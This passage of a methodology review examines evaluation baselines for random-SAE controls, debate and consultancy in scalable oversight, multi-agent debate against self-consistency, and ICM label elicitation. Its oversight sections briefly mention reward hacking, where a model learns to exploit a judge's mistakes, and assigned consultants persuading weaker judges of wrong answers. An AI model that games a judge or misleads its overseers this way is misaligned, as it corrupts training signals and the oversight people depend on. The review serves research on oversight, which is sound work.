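The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which is poor at causal editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is worse at probing. Reporting the best version on each test makes the random baselines look better overall than any single one of them is. Across two models, three layers in total and two types of SAE, the trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. Three training runs per version could easily be too few to detect real differences in the remaining comparisons.

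The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing would therefore score 0.5, from 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second. At the later Gemma layer and on Llama 3 8B, all versions, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. They look alike there because hardly any of them edited the model successfully.

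The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than the label "random" suggests. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to any particular concept, since the activations have 2,304 dimensions. But a feature can learn a good deal without matching a concept that closely. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that start, whereas two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn anything. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681, but even that limit allows a similarity of about 0.31 with such a concept.

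The versions with a fully frozen part are therefore the stricter controls, and their results are more mixed. The frozen encoder's activation patterns come from random projections, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Yet its best single feature identified concepts with 63.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary, because some of its 73,728 random features will correlate with almost any concept.

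### A synthetic test with known features

Nobody knows which features an SAE ought to find in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and others rare, as in real models. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common.

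The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while another type found 3 of the 3,200. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found the right features. TopK's success also shows that the equally common directions could be recovered, so the other types may have failed partly because their training settings did not suit this problem. On real activations, TopK had no such advantage, and its partly random versions again came close to the trained one.

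### When a test cannot tell trained from random

Suppose a researcher reports 72% accuracy with one SAE feature and takes it as evidence that the SAE has learned the model's concepts. Guessing gives 50%, so the gain is 22 points. The frozen decoder, whose directions are random, gains 19 points, so at most about 3 of the 22 points are evidence that learning the directions helped. A rival SAE that scores 73% may be better or may have had a luckier run, since the trained SAE's scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

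The trained SAE may still have learned something despite this result. The test may be too easy, or it may depend on a part of the SAE that was still trainable. Probing, for example, uses only the feature values, which the encoder computes, so a random decoder affects them only indirectly. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train the three handicapped versions alongside it and report the gap on each test separately.

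Researchers can also randomize the language model itself. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on models with random weights often get interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes the same check on a 1-billion-parameter model. The trained model scored only slightly higher on interpretability but clearly higher on probing. Part of the probing gap comes from the language model rather than the SAEs, because ordinary probes also do worse on a random model.

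The random controls cast more doubt on SAEs' successes than on their failures. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with dense probes, and where the SAE probes lost, a random SAE's score would not change that result. The controls matter more for the claim that SAEs discover concepts. Features of the soft-frozen decoder had descriptions almost as accurate as those of trained features, so a partly random SAE might also produce sensible hypotheses about headlines, some of which would pass a statistical test. Peng and colleagues report no such control. Adding one would take one more training run, followed by a comparison of how many hypotheses from each SAE hold up on headlines that neither has used.

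## Debate between models: compute, tuning and the choice of questions

A debate between language models takes several model calls per question, so a baseline that answers once uses much less compute. This makes unequal compute a problem in comparisons with debate, in addition to unequal tuning and task choice.

Researchers use "debate" for two techniques. Oversight debate is a way to supervise strong models. Two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, and the technique works if the judge picks the right answer. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the technique works if the group's final answer improves. Because the two techniques have different goals, success with one is little evidence that the other works.

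### A story the judge cannot read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported a large gain from using debate for oversight. The questions were about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading test with long texts. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. Over three rounds, each debater defended its assigned answer and could quote from the story, while software marked which quotations were genuine. For every turn, the debater wrote 16 candidate arguments, and another model picked the most persuasive.

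The main baseline was consultancy, in which a single model argues for one assigned answer and the judge can question it.

| What the judge had | Accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Accuracy, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | – |

Debate and consultancy were carefully matched in some respects. Both kinds of transcript were limited to 900 words, so debate did not win by showing the judge more text. A debate needed 96 candidate arguments and a consultancy only 48, but the consultant's arguments could be twice as long, so the limit on total generated text was also the same.

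Matching the tuning was harder, because selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Consultants became better at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues see this drop in accuracy as a real weakness of consultancy, since a model trained to win a judge's approval would also become more persuasive. That is reasonable, but someone who only wanted the most accurate consultancy would have left out the selection step.

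The questions also suited debate. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time answered correctly and that fewer than half of the annotators with 45 seconds got right. The answers were therefore clear from the story but hard to find quickly, which helps a method that brings the relevant passages to the judge.

Finding those passages seems to have mattered more than arguing about them. On this task, the judge was much more accurate with a simpler procedure, in which the two models could only submit quotations for their side, than with the full debate, in which they also argued. Natural-language arguments mostly helped the side with the wrong answer.

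### The same debate with nothing hidden

Khan and colleagues had earlier tried debate without a hidden text, using GPT-4 as the judge and both debaters. Debate was less accurate than a single model on nine of ten datasets. The single-model baseline was the best of several prompting methods on each dataset, which slightly overstates its accuracy. They also tried GPT-4 debaters with a weaker judge, Claude 2, and found no improvement. They reported these results in an appendix and recommended QuALITY for further work on debate, partly because a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore them and rely on its own knowledge.

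Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this more widely in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks, used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters, and tried four judges. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Another five had text questions on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, with nothing hidden from the judge, and one combined text with images. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone, without the article.

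| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | debate no better | debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | debate better | debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | debate better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | debate better | debate worse |

The one success in the right-hand column would no longer be significant after a correction for testing four judges. The difference on the image questions was not significant either (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro is no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate gives these two judges a small advantage or none when no information is hidden from them.

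Debate's lead over the unaided judge therefore depends largely on what the judge is missing. On the tasks with articles, every judge did best when it simply read the article, so debate is useful there only if the judge can't read the source, perhaps because it is too long or too specialized. People who supervise very capable models may well be in that position. But they may also be worse at reasoning than the models, and hiding the article from the judge does not simulate that.

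### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy across their tasks, including tasks where it did not beat the judge alone. They warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Suppose the judge accepts the consultant's answer with probability $a$ when it is right and $b$ when it is wrong. If the consultant is right in a share $c$ of cases, the judge's accuracy is

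$$c\,a+(1-c)(1-b)$$

A judge who always believes the consultant has $a=b=1$, so the judge's accuracy is $c$. Assigning the consultant's answer at random sets $c$ to 50%, however much the consultant knows. When Kenton and colleagues looked only at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself, the consultant was right on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden from the judge. The same judge would score 84% on these questions. In a debate, by contrast, one debater always argues for the right answer, even when the debaters are assigned their sides.

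Letting the consultant choose its side (open consultancy) removed much of debate's advantage. On tasks with hidden articles, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate, in which one debater chooses its side and the other has to oppose it. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while the weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure for supervision. In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced by the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they noticed wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more right ones. Randomly assigning the answer a consultant must argue for can therefore be defended as a deliberate stress test of how a judge copes with a persuasive model that is wrong, but it gives a poor estimate of how consultancy would perform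 with a model that usually tries to answer correctly.

### Tests with newer judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used neither hidden text nor forced wrong answers. One model solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle and defended its solution. In the debate version, a critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

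| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

The three large gains are the best evidence so far that debate can help when the judge sees everything. They came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Accepting a wrong solution is the error that matters most if the verdicts are used to train a model. Elasky and colleagues think debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks the criticism instead of repeating it. They found this pattern in only five pairs of models, so they call it a hypothesis.

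Tuning and compute still complicate the result. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Debate also added a critic's work to the consultant's, and the main comparison gave consultancy no extra computation to compensate. A second independent consultant would be a closer match, but Elasky and colleagues tried that only in preliminary experiments. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and Kenton and colleagues had likewise found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. A single critique should therefore be the baseline for any longer debate.

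A judge's answer before the debate is another useful baseline, because it separates what the debate added from what the judge already knew. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people improved on their first answers after a debate but not after a consultancy, where accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Results for model judges were mixed. In one set-up, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068). Because the experiment covers many settings, either change could be due to chance.

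The choice of judge also affects which form of discussion looks best. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. With one pair of models, this method beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but lost by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger judges.

All these experiments use debate only to answer questions, although its main purpose is to provide a training signal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate in training to reduce reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Debate training took more compute than the baseline, so a fair comparison also has to match training compute.

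### Self-consistency and the cost of reading

Multi-agent debate became popular after *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), which reported gains in arithmetic and factual accuracy. In the usual version, three copies of a model answer separately. Each then reads the others' answers and writes a new one, and after a few rounds the most common answer becomes the final one. The 2023 paper acknowledges that debate takes more compute than other prompting methods.

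Part of debate's gain could come from having more answers to choose from. Self-consistency also provides more answers, but without discussion. It samples many answers from one model, independently and with some randomness, and takes the most common. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority of three samples is then right 65% of the time, and a majority of nine 73%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right just 27% of the time. Debate might do better on such a question, because one good argument could persuade the majority. Researchers need to compare debate with self-consistency at the same amount of computation to find out whether discussion adds anything.

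A debate uses more tokens than the same number of independent samples, because its later calls have longer inputs. Three agents debating for three rounds make nine calls to the model, which could be compared with nine independent samples. Suppose the question has 100 tokens and every answer has 300. Each independent sample then has 100 tokens of input and 300 of output. In the second round of the debate, each agent's input is the question and three earlier answers, which is 1,000 tokens. If the whole transcript stays in the input, that rises to 1,900 in the third round.

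| Unit of computation | Debate, 3 agents and 3 rounds | 9 independent samples | Samples affordable on the debate's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Tokens written | 2,700 | 2,700 | 9 |
| Tokens read and written | 11,700 | 3,600 | 29 |
| Cost, if reading a token costs a fifth of writing one | 4,500 | 2,880 | 14 |

Tokens are a better unit than model calls, because a count of calls leaves out how much text the models read. But a plain total of tokens is somewhat unfair to debate, which involves a lot of reading, because input tokens usually cost less than output tokens. Researchers should report input and output tokens separately, so that readers can apply their own prices.

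In an early reanalysis, debate lost its small lead over self-consistency when both methods generated the same number of answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) repeated the original debate experiment on the full test set of GSM8K, the school-level word problems, instead of 100 of them. The original experiment had compared three debating agents with self-consistency over three samples. In the repeat of that comparison, debate scored 83.2% after one round of discussion and self-consistency scored 82.5%. But the agents had produced six answers by then, and self-consistency with six samples scored 85.3%. After another round, debate scored 83.0%, while self-consistency with nine samples scored 88.2%.

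### One setting that rescued a debate method

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared three debate methods with self-consistency, single answers and other prompting techniques on seven datasets, mainly using GPT-3.5. No method was best on all seven datasets. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the best version of the debate method Society of Mind scored 64%, compared with 60% for self-consistency and 65% for Medprompt, which combines solved examples with voting. Multi-Persona, another debate method, came last with 58%.

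In Multi-Persona, an "angel" model answers the question, a "devil" model is instructed to disagree under the standard prompt, and a third model acts as judge. Smit and colleagues changed the devil's prompt to instruct it to agree with the angel a given percentage of the time. On 376 MedQA questions, setting this percentage high improved Multi-Persona's accuracy by about 15%. On the full dataset, setting it to 90% moved Multi-Persona from the worst-performing method to the best.

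Multi-Persona looked poor because of one bad default. The original search was also uneven, covering twelve versions of Society of Mind, which varied the number of agents, the number of rounds and whether to summarize, but only three versions of Multi-Persona, which differed in the maximum number of rounds. Changing that maximum could not stop the devil agent from objecting to correct answers.

The improvement is weaker evidence for debate itself. Under the old prompt, Multi-Persona's final answers were on average less accurate than the angel's first answers, so the discussion was making answers worse. Telling the devil to agree 90% of the time removed most of the disagreement that was meant to make the method work. Smit and colleagues also chose this setting using questions from the same dataset they used for the final score, although an effect this large is unlikely to be just luck.

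The setting carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral, another language model, and more disagreement worked better on a set of deliberately counter-intuitive arithmetic questions. Smit and colleagues also tested what happens when a user cannot tune on the target dataset, choosing each method's settings based on that method's results on two other datasets of the same kind. Self-consistency and Medprompt then did best on the medical datasets. On the non-medical datasets, single answers beat every method except self-consistency and Multi-Persona.

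### Five debate methods against a better prompt

In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*), Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. Their main baseline was chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before answering. No debate method significantly beat it in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

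They still reproduced the earlier successes. With GPT-4o-mini, the debate methods beat a plain request for an answer in 34 of 45 comparisons, so much of the disagreement with earlier papers came from the choice of baseline. The GPT-4o-mini scores also show the effect of the task.

| Method | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 65.3% | 91.1% | 71.7% |
| Chain of thought | 80.7% | 93.6% | 72.9% |
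| Self-consistency | 82.1% | 95.7% | 74.0% |
| Society of Mind | 74.7% | 94.9% | 75.4% |
| Multi-Persona | 75.5% | 90.9% | 51.9% |

Society of Mind beat self-consistency on MATH but lost to it by more than 7 points on MMLU.

This comparison was unfair to some of the debate methods. Society of Mind's standard prompt does not ask for step-by-step reasoning, which alone added 15 points on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues found that adding such an instruction consistently improved the debate methods that lacked it, so Society of Mind's prompt caused part of its deficit. Multi-Persona and two other methods already included step-by-step reasoning, so a missing instruction cannot explain their results.

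Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of agents and rounds, and concluded that poor settings were not a general explanation for debate's weakness. But they left Multi-Persona, which had no wins, out of those tests because its number of agents is fixed and it can stop early. They also did not vary the level of agreement, the setting Smit and colleagues had changed to fix the same method's poor results.

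The proposed remedy was to mix models. When each agent's answer came at random from GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, Society of Mind averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks. The baseline, the mean of the two models' separate chain-of-thought scores, was 72.5%. That is too easy to beat, because a user can choose the better model. In the same paper, GPT-4o-mini with chain of thought averaged 77.0% on its own. The mixed team might have beaten that score with step-by-step prompts, but a fair test would also add voting across the two models to the baseline.

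### Compute-matched tests in 2026

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran that test as part of a study of 23 open models. They compared three agents debating over three rounds with a matched baseline of nine independent samples from the same model.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
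| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate gained 4 points over a single answer, but voting gained slightly more. Only the difference on common-sense questions was significant. Debate wrote 1.06 times as many tokens as voting. Including the text it read, debate used 3.4 times as many, so it roughly tied with voting despite a larger token budget.

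During the discussions, agents changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, and teams of identical models overturned 42.9% of wrong first-round majorities. But such a team starts with only three independent answers, so its discussion has to add as much accuracy as six more votes would. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange of answers.

For mixed teams, Ferreira and colleagues built the voting baseline from the same models in the same proportions. Although the mixed teams overturned more wrong majorities (63.7%), debate averaged 88.4% across 80 teams of three models and voting averaged 89.4%, a small but statistically significant difference.

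A technical fault at first made debate look worse than it was. Long transcripts exceeded the models' context windows (the maximum amount of text they can process at once) without causing an error message. Correcting this moved debate from 1.8 points behind sampling to a tie. Extra tuning of prompts or agents would not have revealed the fault, which hardly affects independent samples because they are much shorter.

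Debate compares less favorably when methods are matched on total tokens rather than on generated text. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of settings with equal token budgets. Debate was significantly better in only 0.5%, fewer than chance alone should produce if the methods were equal and the test used the usual 5% threshold. Self-consistency's advantage was largest with small budgets, where reading other agents' answers left few tokens for reasoning, and nearly disappeared with large ones.

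Debate came out slightly ahead of voting on average in at least one matched comparison, *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), where many wins and losses on individual questions cancelled out. Someone who could predict which questions would benefit could use debate only for those. Low-compute signals from the first answers identified questions on which debate was safe, but not those on which it was useful.

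A baseline with a better prompt can also be harder to beat than one with the same compute as debate, even if it uses fewer tokens. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a small Ministral model scored 62.0% on hard MMLU questions after a debate that took 28,631 tokens. The model scored 70.0% with 1,536 tokens when it gave a single answer with instructions to work carefully and check the result. On hard arithmetic, however, the same instructions lowered the model's score from 24.7% to 18.7%, slightly below debate's 20.7%.

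Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute debate's failures to the usual formats. They argue that agents that compete produce misleading arguments, while agents that seek consensus drop useful disagreements too early. Their collaborative format, which rewards informative and truthful messages, consistently beat earlier debate formats at tasks such as finding errors. This supports their diagnosis, but earlier debate formats are a weak baseline if independent samples do as well with less text to read.

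## Training without labels: coherence maximization against cheap alternatives

Testing multi-agent debate against majority voting removed much of its apparent advantage. In January 2026, researchers compared a method for training language models without correct labels against even simpler baselines, including a prompt whose examples had random labels.

Developers usually adapt a pretrained model to a task by training it on examples that people have labelled. But when people can't tell which answers are right, the model learns their mistakes too. This may become common as models surpass their supervisors. Unsupervised elicitation assumes that a pretrained model has already learned concepts such as correctness and harmlessness, so developers can supply questions without answers and only need to get the model to apply those concepts.

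*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., June 2025) proposed internal coherence maximization (ICM) for training without labels. ICM searches for a set of labels that fit together well according to the model itself. Researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels or put the labelled examples in its prompt.

### The search for coherent labels

Each example is a claim to label true or false, such as "this solution to the maths problem is correct". Write $D$ for the current set of examples $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$. Its score is

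$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example, the model is given all the other examples with their labels and assigns a probability to the remaining label. The natural logs of these probabilities are then added up. If there are four examples and each label gets 90%, the sum is −0.42. If switching one label lowers its own probability to 10% and the others' to 70%, the sum falls to −3.37. Labels that follow a single rule the model understands therefore score well.

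But so does the same label for everything, because a model that has seen nothing but "true" will expect "true" again. The second term, $I(D)$, is there to prevent this. It counts logical contradictions, such as two solutions with different final answers that both have the label "true", or "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both marked true. With the usual $\alpha$ of 50, this penalty is weak. The formula counts a contradictory pair twice, which costs 2 points, as much as a drop of only 0.04 in the sum of log-probabilities. Wen and colleagues found that many contradictions survived if they relied on the score alone, so they added a separate repair step to the search:

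1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Draw another example, preferably one about a question already in the set, and give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. Look for contradictions. For a contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the result if the total score has risen. If it has fallen by $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, and otherwise undo the change.

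The search then returns to step 2 and can draw an example that already has a label, which lets it correct early mistakes. The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and gradually falls. A change that lowers the score by 10 points has a 37% chance of being accepted at the start, but less than 0.2% after 256 steps. Tuning was modest and used no labels. Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered $\alpha$ to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels.

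### Nearly as good as correct labels

ICM was tested on four tasks. On GSM8K, the model had to judge whether a proposed solution was correct. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, it had to judge whether an answer was true. On Alpaca, it had to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. In the fourth task, it had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives test accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B on the other three tasks.

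| Task | Correct labels | ICM labels | Labels written by GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

CCS (contrast-consistent search), an older unsupervised method, trains a probe to give a statement and its negation confident, opposite scores. Wen and colleagues reported the best CCS result across all layers of the model, which favours CCS, but ICM still scored at least 10 points higher.

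The Alpaca row compares ICM with human training labels, which are less reliable than the test labels because one annotator labelled each training pair, while four people voted on each test pair. On the gender task, people were only 60% accurate, so ICM drew out an ability that training on human labels would have hidden.

ICM also worked in a more realistic setting. A reward model trained on ICM labels scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 72.2% for one trained on the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. An assistant trained with the ICM reward model beat one trained with the human-label reward model in 60% of comparisons, as scored by another Anthropic reward model. But human labels did better on average with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet and about 5,000 examples.

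Wen and colleagues were suspicious of results this good, so they repeated the experiments using a file with the labels removed, and one co-author reproduced the findings on a Claude model with different code. They also showed that ICM's labels worked better than randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy. But the main comparison with the untrained model was zero-shot prompting, which means asking for an answer without any examples. It scored about 48% on GSM8K and 50% on Alpaca, no better than guessing. Apart from CCS, they included no baseline to test whether a simpler procedure could get equally good labels from the same model.

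### Random labels, bootstrapping and consistency

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) supplied those baselines in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. They tested ICM's components without the search for mutual predictability.

The simplest alternative was a few-shot prompt in which half the examples, picked at random, were labelled "true" and the other half "false". These labels carry no information about which claims are correct. But Wen and colleagues had used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and even wrongly labelled examples help such a model identify the task and the answer format. On GSM8K, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy about 10 points over zero-shot prompting, to roughly 61%, while 16 correctly labelled examples raised it about 17 points, to about 68%. Random labels therefore produced about 59% of the gain from correct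 ones. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example came within 1 point of few-shot prompting with correct labels. Because the labels in the prompt matter so little on Alpaca, ICM's ability to do without human labels there is less impressive.

Bootstrapping replaces the random labels with the model's own predictions. The model first labels some examples zero-shot. Eight of those predictions go into a prompt for labelling new examples, and the new predictions go into a longer prompt of up to 128 examples. A variant that kept only the most confident predictions was not much better after several rounds.

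The consistency variant uses the same kind of logical constraint as ICM. For each maths problem, it finds the solution that the model most confidently labels "true", treats that solution's final answer as correct, and labels every solution with a different answer "false". Shrivastava and colleagues applied this rule only to the training examples, because a user with a single answer to check would have nothing to compare it with.

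They also used each method to fine-tune the model repeatedly. The method labelled 512 examples, the model trained on them, and the updated model helped to label the next 512. The table shows how much each method closed the gap between the zero-shot model and a model given correct labels.

| Source of labels | Few-shot prompting | Repeated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels (for fine-tuning, predictions from prompts with random labels) | 53–93% | 62–96% |
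| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

These ranges leave out the gender task, where random labels made the model less accurate than no examples at all, although one round of bootstrapping was enough to match correct labels. That task also shows how unstable it can be to report results as a percentage of the gap between zero-shot prompting and correct labels. Wen and colleagues measured about 65% accuracy for zero-shot prompting and 80% with correct labels, while Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% and 78%. One extra point of accuracy closes 7% of the first gap and 33% of the second.

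The success of the simple methods depended on small training sets. The experiments above used roughly 2,000 examples, as Wen and colleagues had. With about 30,000, training on correct labels gained about another 10 points, but most of the unsupervised baselines gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues think that large training runs teach the model something new, and that unsupervised labels cannot do this. They did not test ICM at that size. Comparing methods on 2,000 examples therefore favoured every unsupervised method, including the new baselines.

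### Correct answers hidden in the constraint

In their blog post *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen and colleagues describe the constraint for TruthfulQA as a rule that two different answers to the same question can't both be correct. But Shrivastava and colleagues found that the scheme actually grouped answers by their true labels, so all the correct answers to a question had to get one label and all the incorrect answers the other.

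They give the example of a question about the largest European city that doesn't host its country's government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers in the dataset, so the constraint forces them to share a label. A model that can't reliably label Saint Petersburg can still get all four right by rejecting London, which is a capital. It makes one decision per question instead of one per answer, and can base that decision on the answer that is easiest to label.

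Wen and colleagues checked their result by removing the labels from the file, but this would not have removed the leak if the file kept the identifiers that define the groups. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the scheme for comparison, so the leak may have helped the consistency baselines too. Both sides' TruthfulQA scores are therefore weak evidence about what either method could do without any labels.

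### A space at the end of the prompt

The original prompts also ended with a space, which was a small error. Language models of the Llama family normally treat the space before a word as part of that word's token. After "The capital of France is", a likely next token is " Paris", including the space. If the prompt already ends with a space, the model has to continue from a position that seldom occurs before a word in its training text. That position does occur before numbers, so the model tends to write one. In Shrivastava and colleagues' example, it continues with a distance from Spain in kilometres.

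In the experiments, the model could only choose between "true" and "false", so it could not answer with a number. The unusual position may still have made its choices less accurate. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly for zero-shot prompting and more for prompting with random labels. The error may therefore have lowered the scores of both the zero-shot baseline and ICM, which depends on prompts full of examples.

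This makes the newer study's comparison unfair in the opposite direction. Its baselines used the corrected prompt, while its ICM scores came from the original paper, as Shrivastava and colleagues state next to their results. If a bootstrapped model scores 2 points higher than ICM, the missing space could account for the whole difference.

This problem does not affect the shares of the gap in the table, because Shrivastava and colleagues did the zero-shot, baseline and correct-label runs themselves. Their results show that a simple method can close most of the gap on these datasets. It is still unknown whether ICM would beat that method with the same prompt.

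### Attempts to run ICM again

The obvious remedy was to run ICM with the corrected prompt, but Shrivastava and colleagues could not get the original version to work. They ran the official code on Alpaca and the gender task, using hyperparameters that Wen and colleagues confirmed were the ones used for the published results. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46%, no better than guessing, before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it rose to about 65% and then drifted down to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar trouble.

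Shrivastava and colleagues refused to report early-stopped scores, though a defender of ICM might propose stopping the Alpaca run at 75%. Knowing that accuracy has peaked requires the correct labels, which a user of an unsupervised method does not have. Accuracy also fluctuates during the search, so reporting the peak would introduce selection bias.

ICM's own score might provide a legitimate stopping rule, because computing it requires no ground-truth labels. The score would need to be averaged over the labels ICM has assigned, since each additional one adds a negative term to the sum. It is unknown whether this average was highest near the accuracy peak.

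Compute was another obstacle. To decide whether to keep a new label, ICM recomputes the probability of every label in the set, which takes one pass through the model per label. Building a final set of $n$ labels therefore takes at least about $n^2/2$ passes, or an average of $n/2$ per example. That is about 33,000 passes for 256 examples and 2.1 million for 2,048. The compute needed for the simple baselines grows only linearly, because each round of bootstrapping takes one pass per example.

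| Method, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama | Examples | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ICM, on four H200 chips | 256 | hours |
| Bootstrapping, prompts of up to 128 examples | 1,000 | about 40 minutes |
| Bootstrapping, prompts of up to 32 examples | 1,000 | a few minutes |

Wen and colleagues had given a much lower figure of 2.0 to 3.9 forward passes per example. Another appendix of the revised paper describes the same numbers as counts of iterations, each taking many passes. If the numbers do count iterations, the two groups' accounts of the compute required agree.

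### Does mutual predictability matter?

Wen and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply. In their revised paper, from the same month as the criticism, they still call mutual predictability the most important term in the score. They argue that removing the consistency constraint often leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged and mainly makes the search more likely to give every example the same label. They report that this happened almost every time on Alpaca, so the constraint was essential there.

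Others who worked with the method later doubted this ranking. In the comments on the forum announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a mentor of the follow-up project reported that a probe based on ICM's principle had closed nearly all of the gap to correct labels with the first hyperparameters he tried. CCS later turned out to do about as well on the same kind of data, and he became more sceptical that mutual predictability explained ICM's success. A reader replicating ICM also found that consistency and prompt words such as "truthfulness" mattered much more than mutual predictability.

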